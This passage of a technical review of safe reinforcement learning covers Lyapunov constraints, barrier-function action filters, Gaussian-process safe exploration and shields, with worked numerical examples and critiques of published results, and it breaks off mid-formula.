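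Chow and colleagues also tested model-free versions, which started from a random policy and learned from either the agent's position or an image of the grid. Once training found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe, while the Lagrangian versions were more prone to violations. This is encouraging, but costs are easy to estimate accurately in a grid with four moves.

### Continuous actions and approximate proofs

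A robot's motor commands are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and actions to check. Chow, Nachum and colleagues propose two ways to deal with this in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019).

The first, parameter projection, changes the network's weights subject to a linear approximation of the Lyapunov constraints. It can't impose one constraint per state, so it averages the constraints over sampled states. With a constant ε, the result is the same constraint that CPO uses. Most of what distinguished the Lyapunov method is then lost, because caution in one state can offset a serious breach in another.

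The second, action projection, keeps a constraint in each state. The policy proposes an action a_θ, and an extra layer moves it as little as possible to satisfy a linear version of the constraint. If g is the gradient of predicted future cost with respect to the action, measured at the baseline's action a_B, the output is

a = a_θ − λg,  where λ = max(0, (gᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ε) / gᵀg)

The published formula has a plus sign in front of λ, but minimising the stated distance gives a minus. Costs are discounted here, so ε is (1 − γ) times the unused budget. With γ = 0.99 and 3 units unused, ε is 0.03. If a_B = 0, a_θ = 1 and g = 0.05, then λ = (0.05 − 0.03)/0.0025 = 8, and the layer reduces the action from 1 to 0.6.

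The proof now depends on a neural network's estimate of future cost. If errors in the estimates cause the real constraint to be broken by 0.2 at every step, the limit on expected cost in the earlier 10-step example rises from 5 to 7. Over 1,000 steps, the same error would add 200 to the limit. In the 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues claim safety during training only if one ignores errors from function approximation. They add a fallback update that lowers the cost when such errors lead to a violation.

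In simulated tasks with a running robot, a speed limit and hazards to avoid, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while the cost under the Lagrangian method hovered around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. On a harder task, where a wheeled robot with a laser scanner had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles hard, every method ended with an average cost above the limit, so the Lyapunov methods' theoretical guarantee did not carry over to the trained networks. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit.

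They also ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which drove about 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. It avoided obstacles and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path, but it wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. No other policy was tested on the robot, so the trial doesn't show how much of the good behaviour came from the Lyapunov layer.

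### Barrier functions and the action filter

A Lyapunov function for stability pushes the system towards one target state. If the only aim is to avoid harm, this is more than necessary. A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set, and its discrete-time condition is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s),  with η between 0 and 1

where s′ is the next state. After t steps, h is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. With η = 0, h may never fall at all. With η = 1, the next state only has to be safe, so the agent may rush up to the boundary. Values in between let it move freely in the interior but force it to slow down near the edge.

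An action filter uses this condition to correct a learned policy. Given the proposed action a_RL and a dynamics model f, it solves

minimise (a − a_RL)²  subject to  h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − η) h(s)

at every control step. If the constraint is linear in a, this is a quadratic program, and standard solvers are fast enough to run it during operation.

For the pendulum, the lean angle alone makes a poor barrier, because the motor changes the speed at once and the angle only afterwards. Kushwaha and Biron use position and angle alone in their cart-pole example, so in continuous time their constraint doesn't contain the motor's force at all. A barrier for a rod that leans to the right could instead be

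h = 20 − θ − 0.5ω

with θ in degrees and ω in degrees per second. At 20 degrees this requires ω ≤ 0, so the rod can't move any further out. A mirror image covers leans to the left.

For example, suppose a one-metre rod is at θ = 10 and ω = 12, so h = 4. The time step is 0.1 seconds and η = 0.25. Gravity accelerates the rod outwards by 97.6 degrees per second squared, and the motor adds an acceleration a. One step later, θ is 11.2, ω is 21.76 + 0.1a, and h is −2.08 − 0.05a. The condition requires h to be at least 0.75 × 4 = 3, so a must be −101.6 or lower. If the policy outputs −60, the next state would still be safe, with h = 0.92, but the rod would approach the limit faster than the condition allows, so the filter replaces −60 with −101.6.

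On the next step, the same calculation requires a to be −117.4 or lower. A motor that can hold the rod only up to 12 degrees has a maximum magnitude of 116.9, so the filter has no permitted action, even though h is 3 and the state counts as safe. The error is in h, which does not account for the motor's limit. With that motor, the rod was already certain to fall in the first state. A function is a valid barrier only if, for every state in its safe set, some available action satisfies the condition. Proving this is often the hard part.

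When the model and barrier are valid, the filter gives a worst-case guarantee during both training and deployment. One of the best-known examples is a 2019 system by Cheng and colleagues, which Kushwaha and Biron describe as a learned policy plus a correction from a barrier filter. In a second version, the agent also keeps the sum of its earlier corrections, which steers its exploration away from actions the filter has already changed. According to Kushwaha and Biron, filtered agents needed 30 to 60 per cent fewer samples than unfiltered ones on pendulum and car-following tasks, and had few or no violations at deployment. They caution that tasks and measures differ too much between papers to compare methods directly.

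### Known failures and proposed remedies

Many recent methods learn the Lyapunov or barrier function with a neural network. The network may satisfy the conditions on the states in its training data and violate them elsewhere. A new policy visits new states, so improving the policy can invalidate its proof. Kushwaha and Biron describe a remedy in which a verifier searches for a state that violates the condition, adds it to the training data and repeats until it finds none. Another remedy uses a theorem that allows violations in sufficiently small regions, but one still has to show that the regions are small enough.

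Designers usually handle an infeasible filter by adding a slack variable, which allows constraint violations but penalises them. The program then always has a solution, but a penalty replaces the guarantee, much as in constrained optimisation. Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack can also hide a bad model. A backup controller is another option, though it can only help if it takes over before the system reaches a state with no safe action.

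A filter that has to satisfy both a barrier and a Lyapunov condition can deadlock. For example, a cart near the end of its track may have to move closer to the end to get back under the pole, while the barrier forbids it. A common solution is to put slack only on the Lyapunov condition, so the agent can temporarily give up progress but not safety. The pole may then fall if its angle isn't part of a barrier.

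Scaling is probably the most serious obstacle. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the pendulum, which has two variables, and a trillion for a system with six. Kushwaha and Biron give these practical limits:

| Technique | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Checking a Lyapunov condition on a grid | 6 to 8 state variables |
| Verifying a neural function by searching for counterexamples | 12 state variables |
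| Action filter with a hand-designed barrier | 20 to 30 state variables |
| Learned neural function | 50 to 100 state variables |
| Separate filters for several agents | 10 to 20 agents |

The learned functions have been applied to the largest systems, but mostly without checking every state. A network can also approximate the filter's quadratic program to save computing time, but an imperfect approximation no longer guarantees that the constraint holds.

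### Planning ahead with a learned barrier

A one-step filter can approve an action that leads to a state with no safe action. Model predictive control, a standard engineering technique, reduces this risk by planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first action and then planning again. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) adds a barrier condition to every step of the plan.

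Kaypak and colleagues' agent starts without knowing the dynamics or the safe set. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the agent trains a barrier network on these labels. It also trains several networks that each predict the next state and estimate the noise. The planner samples many action sequences and discards those where the expected h after a step falls below κ times its current value, where κ corresponds to 1 − η. They report that the method outperformed the baselines in simulation studies.

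With random disturbances, a condition on the expected value of h can't rule out a violation, so they bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. An earlier bound relied on the largest possible drop of h below its expected value. Their barrier network has outputs between −1 and 1, so this drop could be as large as 2, although drops of that size are extremely unlikely. The new bound uses the probability of large drops instead. For example, suppose h starts at 0.5, κ is 1, the noise is Gaussian, and h varies with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 per step. Over 100 steps, the older bound on the probability of a violation is 55 per cent, and the new one is about 10 per cent.

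Even the better figure is weak for a safety-critical machine, and it depends on κ = 1, which requires that the expected h never fall. With κ = 0.9, the safety margin in the formula shrinks to half a per cent of its starting value after 50 steps, and the bound becomes almost useless. The theorem also requires the condition to hold for the real system, but the planner checks it only against the learned dynamics and barrier.

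## High-probability guarantees while the dynamics are being learned

If a learned model, such as the one in Kaypak and colleagues' planner, is inaccurate, the real system can leave the safe set. Other methods bound the model's error and treat a state as safe only if it is safe under every model within that bound. The agent starts in a small set of states that an engineer already knows to be safe. It collects data there, uses the data to certify some neighbouring states, moves into them and repeats. These methods normally guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never leaves the true safe set, even during training.

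### Keeping a way back

A state can satisfy the specification but be impossible to escape, such as the floor of a crater whose walls are too steep for a rover to climb. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore requires that an exploring agent always be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds an unknown safety function. Its agent knows where each move leads but must learn from noisy measurements which states are safe.

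Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe a newer algorithm of this type, which they tested on a map of Martian terrain. Each cell s of the map has a safety value g(s), equal to minus the tangent of the slope there, and the rover may enter only cells with g(s) ≥ h. A maximum slope of 29 degrees makes h about −0.55. A new cell has to meet three conditions:

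1. Its value must be at least h even in the worst case. If ℓ(s′) is the lowest value that the data allow at a certified cell s′, the test is ℓ(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h. Here L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that g can change per unit of distance.
2. The rover must be able to reach the cell in one move from the cells certified earlier.
3. The rover must be able to get back to those cells by passing only through cells that meet the first condition.

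Suppose L is 0.08 per cell and the lowest value consistent with the data at the rover's position is −0.40. An adjacent cell has a value of at least −0.48 and passes the first test. A cell two steps away could be as low as −0.56, so the rover has to take a closer measurement first. The crater floor fails the third condition, no matter how flat it is.

### A prediction with an error band

The 2016 method gets its worst-case values from a Gaussian process, which fits an unknown function and returns both a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. After n measurements y with noise variance ρ², the formulas are

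μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x)

where the vector k(x) contains the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, and the matrix K contains those among the measured inputs themselves.

With k(x, x) = 1 and ρ² = 0.01, a single measurement reduces σ from 1 to 0.10 at the measured input. σ falls to 0.44 at inputs whose kernel value with the measured input is 0.9, and hardly changes where that value is 0.1. The error band μ(x) ± βσ(x) is therefore narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. For a safety proof, β has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside the band at every input.

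*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) used such a band to learn where a fixed controller is safe. Here the unknown function is part of the dynamics, so the agent no longer knows in advance where its actions lead. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to a policy that changes as the agent learns.

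### Enlarging the region of attraction

A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy brings the system to its target without leaving the set. For a pendulum with a weak motor, it consists of the angles and speeds from which the policy returns the rod to upright. A better policy can have a larger region.

The 2017 algorithm assumes that the next state is f(x, u) = f₀(x, u) + e(x, u), where f₀ is an engineer's model and e is its unknown error. It allows noisy measurements but no random disturbances in the system. The engineer also supplies a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and an initial policy that works near the target. If v decreases in one step from every state with 0 < v(x) ≤ c, then every state with v(x) ≤ c is in the region of attraction.

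The algorithm then repeats five steps.

**Bounding the next value of v.** The Gaussian process predicts the next state as μ(x, u), with an error of at most βσ(x, u). If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, its next value is at most

U(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u)

The theoretical version keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so that later data can't withdraw a certificate from a state-action pair.

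**Checking the decrease on a grid.** The algorithm checks grid points spaced so that every state lies within a distance τ of one. At each grid point, the policy π has to satisfy

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ,  with L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin L_Δτ covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ from a grid point can change v(x) by L_vτ. It also changes the state and action together by up to (L_π + 1)τ, the next state by up to L_f times that amount, and the next value of v by up to L_v times more.

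For example, let L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 1, so that L_Δ = 8. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.08. At a grid point with v = 1, the upper bound on the next value must be below 0.92. If the predicted value is 0.85 and the error in the next state is at most 0.03, the bound is 0.85 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.91 and the point passes. If the error may be 0.04, the bound rises to 0.93 and the point fails.

To find the certified region, the algorithm takes the largest c for which every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes. Grid points very close to the target can never pass, because v is smaller there than the margin. The theoretical version therefore treats states in the initial safe set as already certified.

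**Choosing where to sample.** A state-action pair (x, u) is safe to try if x is in the certified region and U(x, u) ≤ c, since the next state is then also in the region. The exploratory action may increase v, because the current policy can bring the system back afterward. Among the safe pairs, the algorithm picks the one with the widest band and uses the current policy as a backup on the way there.

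Gradient descent adjusts the policy to reduce its predicted long-term cost plus a penalty, λ(U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δτ). The algorithm then computes the new policy's certified region. If this region is smaller than before, the agent can go back to the previous policy.

The penalty resembles the one in the Lagrangian method, but here it only helps the search for a good policy. Safety depends on the grid check that follows.

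The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no sample takes the system out of it. After finitely many samples, the idealised algorithm also explores at least as much as an oracle that knows the next value of v to accuracy ε within the safe set. This exploration guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified region. It also requires finding the policy with the largest possible certified region, which is intractable, so the practical algorithm keeps only the safety guarantee.

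### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a pendulum whose motor can't bring it back once it tilts past a certain angle. They gave the agent a linear model with too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy, optimal for this model, applied too little torque and had a small region of attraction. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

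After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true region, and the policy performed much better than it had initially. The pendulum never fell during learning. Fifty samples is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of steps in the CRAX benchmark, although the agent here began with a rough model and a working controller.

The theorem doesn't fully cover this experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical bands too conservative and fixed β at 2, which gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately rather than for all states together. A band of two standard deviations contains a normally distributed value about 95 per cent of the time. If the errors at 100 states were independent, all 100 would fall within their bands less than 1 per cent of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the true probability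 should be much higher, but they don't state a value of δ for the whole run.

### The cost of the grid

At a million checks per second, one pass over the trillion points of a six-variable grid takes more than 11 days, and the algorithm repeats the pass after every policy update. Halving the margin requires halving the grid spacing, which multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

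Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the check need not run in real time, because the agent can safely keep using an already certified policy indefinitely. To handle higher dimensions, they suggest using a grid that is fine only where necessary. Vignola and colleagues avoid the grid by testing policies on sampled dynamics models, but their guarantee bounds only the expected cost.

### How much smoothness to assume

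Data from inside the safe set give no information about states outside it unless the two are related. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove this in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They represent the agent's knowledge as a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of pairs from which every possible next state satisfies the constraints and has an action in the zone. Once the agent has found the largest zone its knowledge allows, it can expand further only by ruling out next states for pairs outside the zone. Since all its data come from inside the zone, it needs some continuity assumption to do this.

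Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone for the current model and exploring that zone to remove from the model every possible transition that conflicts with the data or the assumed Lipschitz constant. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. Eventually both stop changing, which they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The zone at equilibrium can be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge could use, and further safe exploration cannot enlarge it without stronger assumptions.

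Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the ideal zone their algorithm recovers when the assumed constant is too high. The two tasks were a pendulum and a double integrator, which is a point mass on a line that must stay within position and speed limits.

| Task | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of ideal zone recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 100% |
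| Double integrator | 2.00 | 1.1% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 0.8% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 9% |

For the double integrator, an estimate 10 per cent too high does no harm, but one 16 per cent too high stops exploration almost at once. Each expansion depends on data from the previous one, so a failure in an early round also prevents all the later gains. This sensitivity to overestimates is awkward for engineers, who would normally choose a generous upper bound to be safe. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable zone, though never below the true value. But data from inside the zone can only show that an estimate is too low there, not that it is high enough for the states outside.

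The safe starting region matters just as much. When the double integrator's agent knew the exact dynamics only at the target, it recovered 0.04 per cent of the ideal zone. Knowing them up to one grid unit from the target raised this to 0.44 per cent, and knowing them up to two units raised it to 100 per cent. This dependence varies by task. A simulated unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle recovered 96 per cent with no exactly known region, because it could start from states that faced away from the obstacle.

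Yang and colleagues report no violations in any of the three tasks. In these tests, the initial set of possible next states always contained the true one, and the assumed constants for the double integrator were never below the true value. The results are good evidence of how far an agent can explore when the assumptions hold, but they don't show what happens when they fail. Yang and colleagues do show that an agent with a wrong model remains safe if the worst outcome in the model is at least as bad as the real one.

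Scaling is again a problem. Finding every transition that conflicts with the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the method uses an approximation. The approximation's worst-case running time still grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. With two state variables, doubling the number of points per axis quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies this time by at least 64.

### A band that is wide enough

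For a Gaussian process, the necessary width depends on how complicated the unknown function is. The 2017 theorem uses

β = B + 4ρ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ measures how much information the samples so far could provide and ρ now bounds the size of the noise. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the space associated with the kernel, a single number that measures its complexity. With ρ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is 2.5 if B is 1 but 6.5 if B is 5. The fixed value of 2 in the pendulum experiment would be too small in both cases. Someone has to choose B before seeing the function, and B has no simple physical meaning.

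In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues make this criticism of safe Bayesian optimisation, a related technique that tunes a system's settings and tries only those it has certified. They argue that implementations usually replace the theoretical band with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee, and that the bound on the norm is a major obstacle to real use.

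One reason for the rules of thumb is that the older theoretical bands were too wide to certify anything useful. With B = 1 and the same γ and δ as above, the formula that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in 2016 gives a band of about 1,000 standard deviations after 50 measurements. The newer formula makes the band much more practical, so width is now a weaker reason for using rules of thumb, but choosing B is still a problem.

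### Cheaper exploration without the norm bound

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements (the Nadaraya–Watson estimator). This removes the explicit bound B and leaves the Lipschitz constant L as the main smoothness assumption. They argue that L is easier to estimate from data. The estimator is also much faster to update. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes about eight times as long. The new method keeps running totals for each cell of the map, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so the update time stays constant.

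The error bound has two parts. One comes from measurement noise and shrinks with more data. The other is Lλ, where λ is the radius within which measurements are averaged, because a measurement at distance λ may differ from the local value by that amount. With the settings for the 20 × 20 test map (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never fall below 0.08, which also weakens the guarantee about reward. With γ = 0.99, the bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the optimum is at least 16, on a scale where the maximum is 100 if each reward is at most 1.

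On the Martian terrain, the new algorithm explored in 0.79 seconds and earned a mean reward of 0.98, while a Gaussian-process baseline took 10.73 seconds and earned 0.57. The new algorithm had no safety violations, but the baseline had one during exploration. A method with a high-probability guarantee can therefore still enter an unsafe state in practice, although one violation isn't enough to tell which assumption failed. Murali and colleagues fixed the baseline's confidence parameter at 4.1 and had to change its published settings to reproduce earlier results.

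The paper's claim to certify nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline is harder to accept. It reports 1,979 certified states against the baseline's 674, but a 40 × 40 map has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth are unsafe. The baseline also used a rule that stops expansion early, so it wasn't run to certify as much of the map as possible.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the new algorithm needs more measurements than the baseline. That trade is better suited to a rover with a slow processor than to a system where each measurement risks wear or damage. They used the same L for the randomly generated map and for Mars, so they presumably chose it rather than estimating it from the terrain. The sharp drop in the double-integrator results suggests that the choice of L deserves as much scrutiny as B.

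### Certifying a set with fresh data

In most real systems, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. If gusts of wind are unbounded, for example, there may be no useful set that the system can be guaranteed never to leave. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead look for a set where, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

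The algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. It starts from the whole permitted region and works backwards from step N. At each step, it estimates from data the probability of staying inside, subtracts an allowance for statistical error and picks the best action. It then discards the states whose final value is below 1 − ε. Removing states makes it harder to stay inside, so the algorithm repeats the calculation on the smaller set until no more states are discarded.

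Hashimoto and colleagues' statistical bound applies only to a set chosen independently of the data used to certify it. A search through many candidates may find one that looks safe only because of chance features of the data. They therefore use one dataset to construct the set and a new, independent one to certify it. If the set passes, it has the required property with confidence at least η. Each attempt to enlarge the set needs fresh certification data, which increases the total amount of data that learning requires.

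In this certificate, η describes how reliable the data are, while ε describes what may happen in a run even when the data are good. With N = 1 and ε = 0.001, the certificate guarantees only a 1.8 per cent chance of staying inside for 4,000 steps, although the actual chance may be far higher.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. They used the set as a shield around two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, and trained each with 30 random seeds for 4,000 steps.

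| | Runs with no violations | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The learning algorithm and its exploration settings were the same with and without the shield, so the shield is very likely responsible for the difference in safety. Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The lower success rate for SARSA makes sense because the car has to build up speed near the edge of the safe region, where the shield restricts it.

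The experiment doesn't directly test the certificate, because Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the allowance for statistical error by hand instead of deriving it from η. Their method also needs an initial safe set and a grid, which in this experiment had 6,000 points for the car's position and speed.

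## Proofs from a known model: shields

Hashimoto and colleagues had to estimate their safe set from samples and leave a margin for statistical error. If engineers can write down in advance what each action may lead to, an algorithm can compute the set exactly. A shield then blocks every action that could lead out of the set, during training and after deployment. The safety proof depends only on the model and the shield, so it holds for any policy, including an untrained network.

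*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard construction for shields, which takes a safety rule and a model of the environment and solves a game between the agent and the environment.

### Writing the rule

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gp means that p holds at every step from now on, Xp that p holds at the next step, and Fp that p holds now or at some later step. "Never enter the lava" becomes G ¬lava.

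In the technical sense, a rule is a safety rule if every violation shows after finitely many steps. G ¬lava is a safety rule because the robot breaks it the moment it enters the lava, but F goal is not, since a robot that hasn't reached the goal may still get there. Goodall and colleagues therefore leave F out of the part of LTL they use for safety, and allow negation only on basic facts such as "lava".

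Some rules need a memory. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose valve, to limit wear, must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of this rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

so a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps. A program can translate such a formula into a monitor, a small automaton that records only what the rule needs to know about the past. Here it records how recently the valve changed. If the algorithm pairs every state of the environment with every state of the monitor, the rule reduces to never entering certain pairs.

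### Solving the safety game

Consider a robot that has to get from A1 to C1 on this grid:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | floor | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | ice | floor |
| **2** | floor | ice | floor |
| **1** | start | lava | goal |

The robot can move north, south, east or west. On ice it may slide one cell south instead of making the move it chose. Everywhere else its moves succeed, and a wall stops it.

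The algorithm treats the slide as the move of an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds any state where every action has at least one possible outcome already in the set:

1. The set contains only B1, the lava.
2. B2 joins, because any move from there may turn into a slide into the lava.
3. B3 joins, because any move from there may turn into a slide to B2.
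4. No other state joins. From B4 the robot can safely go east or west, and every cell in columns A and C also has a safe move.

The remaining states form the winning region, which is an inductive invariant like the pendulum's. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region. It therefore blocks east in A1, A2 and A3, west in C1, C2 and C3, and south in B4. The robot has to cross along row 4, which takes eight moves instead of the four needed along row 2.

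The water tank example shows that a shield can block an action that would cause a violation only seconds later. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which may add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the game, which has 602 states, and isn't written into the rule.

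Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action would leave a nonzero chance of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

### Masking and replacing actions

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, as versions of PPO and DQN can. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

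When a shield replaces an action, the agent needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the agent picks east in A3, the shield substitutes north, and the robot receives a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either crediting east with the reward, so that the agent may keep choosing east forever, or recording a penalty for east. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions by itself. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend crediting the action the robot carried out, which here is north.

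The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This lets the agent update its estimates for several actions in a single step.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

- A robot on two small grids had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent.
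- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall.
- A submarine in the Atari game Seaquest had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers.
- A controller had to run the water tank with as little energy as possible.

The shielded agents broke none of these rules. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents tended to learn faster on the grids, the car task and the water tank, but in Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute.

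The shields took little computation because they left out most of the task. The car's neural network used the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator. The grid models were exact. These results confirm that the construction works when the model is correct and the shield gets the true state, but they can't show how well it works with a faulty model or sensor.

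### From possible slides to probable ones

If B4 were icy too, all of column B would be dangerous, and the worst-case shield would never let the robot cross, however rare the slides were. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk instead.

For this the model needs probabilities. Suppose that on ice the robot slides with probability 0.1. A model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a formula, finds the risk of each action:

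risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching the lava from s′ that any policy can achieve. In B2, the best the robot can do is to leave eastwards or westwards, which fails with probability 0.1. In B3, it has to slide twice to reach the lava, so the lowest risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Crossing | Moves from start to goal | Risk of stepping east from column A |
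|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 |

The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 lets the robot use row 3 but not row 2. If the robot slides to B2 anyway, every action there has a risk above the threshold. A common fallback is to permit only the least risky actions, which at B2 are east and west.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents on a larger grid of this type, where sloping tiles pushed the robot north or south with probability 0.1. They tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, using five runs per setting. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell into the lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

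### A threshold per step is not a limit per run

Suppose the robot repeatedly steps from A3 to B3 and back. Each trip has a risk of 0.01, so the shield permits every one. After 100 trips, the probability that the robot has fallen into the lava is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A threshold of 0.001 would only delay the problem, as in the earlier example of 1,000-step runs.

The threshold limits only the risk of one action followed by the safest possible behaviour. The agent can take another risk at the next step, and the calculation ignores the risks it has already run. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give an example with a limit of 0.1 over four steps. In it, a policy is safe only if it takes the risky action at most once, but the shield permits that action every time. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold is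 therefore true of the risk of each action but not of the risk of a whole run.

A shield could instead add up the risks the agent has already taken and block further risky actions once the total reaches a set limit. Koenighofer and colleagues note that policies built this way tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

### A limit that holds for the whole run

A worst-case shield is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can be both.

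Their proof uses an environment with five states. We can picture a door that leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has one harmless action and one that leads straight into lava. The probability of reaching lava must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly action in only one room, whichever room it is, stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always ends in lava.

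Suppose the robot is in the left room and the policy picks the deadly action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in the right room, which the shield can't observe. A shield that permits the deadly action in both rooms isn't safe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues first describe two simple ways to fill in the missing information. An optimistic shield counts only the risks on the path the robot has taken, and treats the policy as if it had behaved as safely as possible on all other paths. It never interferes with a safe policy, but here it permits the deadly action in both rooms. A pessimistic shield treats the policy as if it had behaved as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It guarantees that the limit is kept but blocks the deadly action in both rooms, and in their experiments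 it was no more permissive than a worst-case shield.

Their remedy is to permit the deadly action in only one of the rooms. A shield that permits it only on the left meets the limit exactly, and permitting any additional policy would break the limit. They call such a shield saturated. There are usually many saturated shields, and none permits every policy that another does.

To build towards one, the algorithm starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then takes a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led up to it, and adds them one at a time. After each addition it computes the worst probability of a violation that any permitted policy could produce:

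V(h) = max over permitted choices d of Σ d(a) P(s′ | s, a) V(h, d, a, s′)

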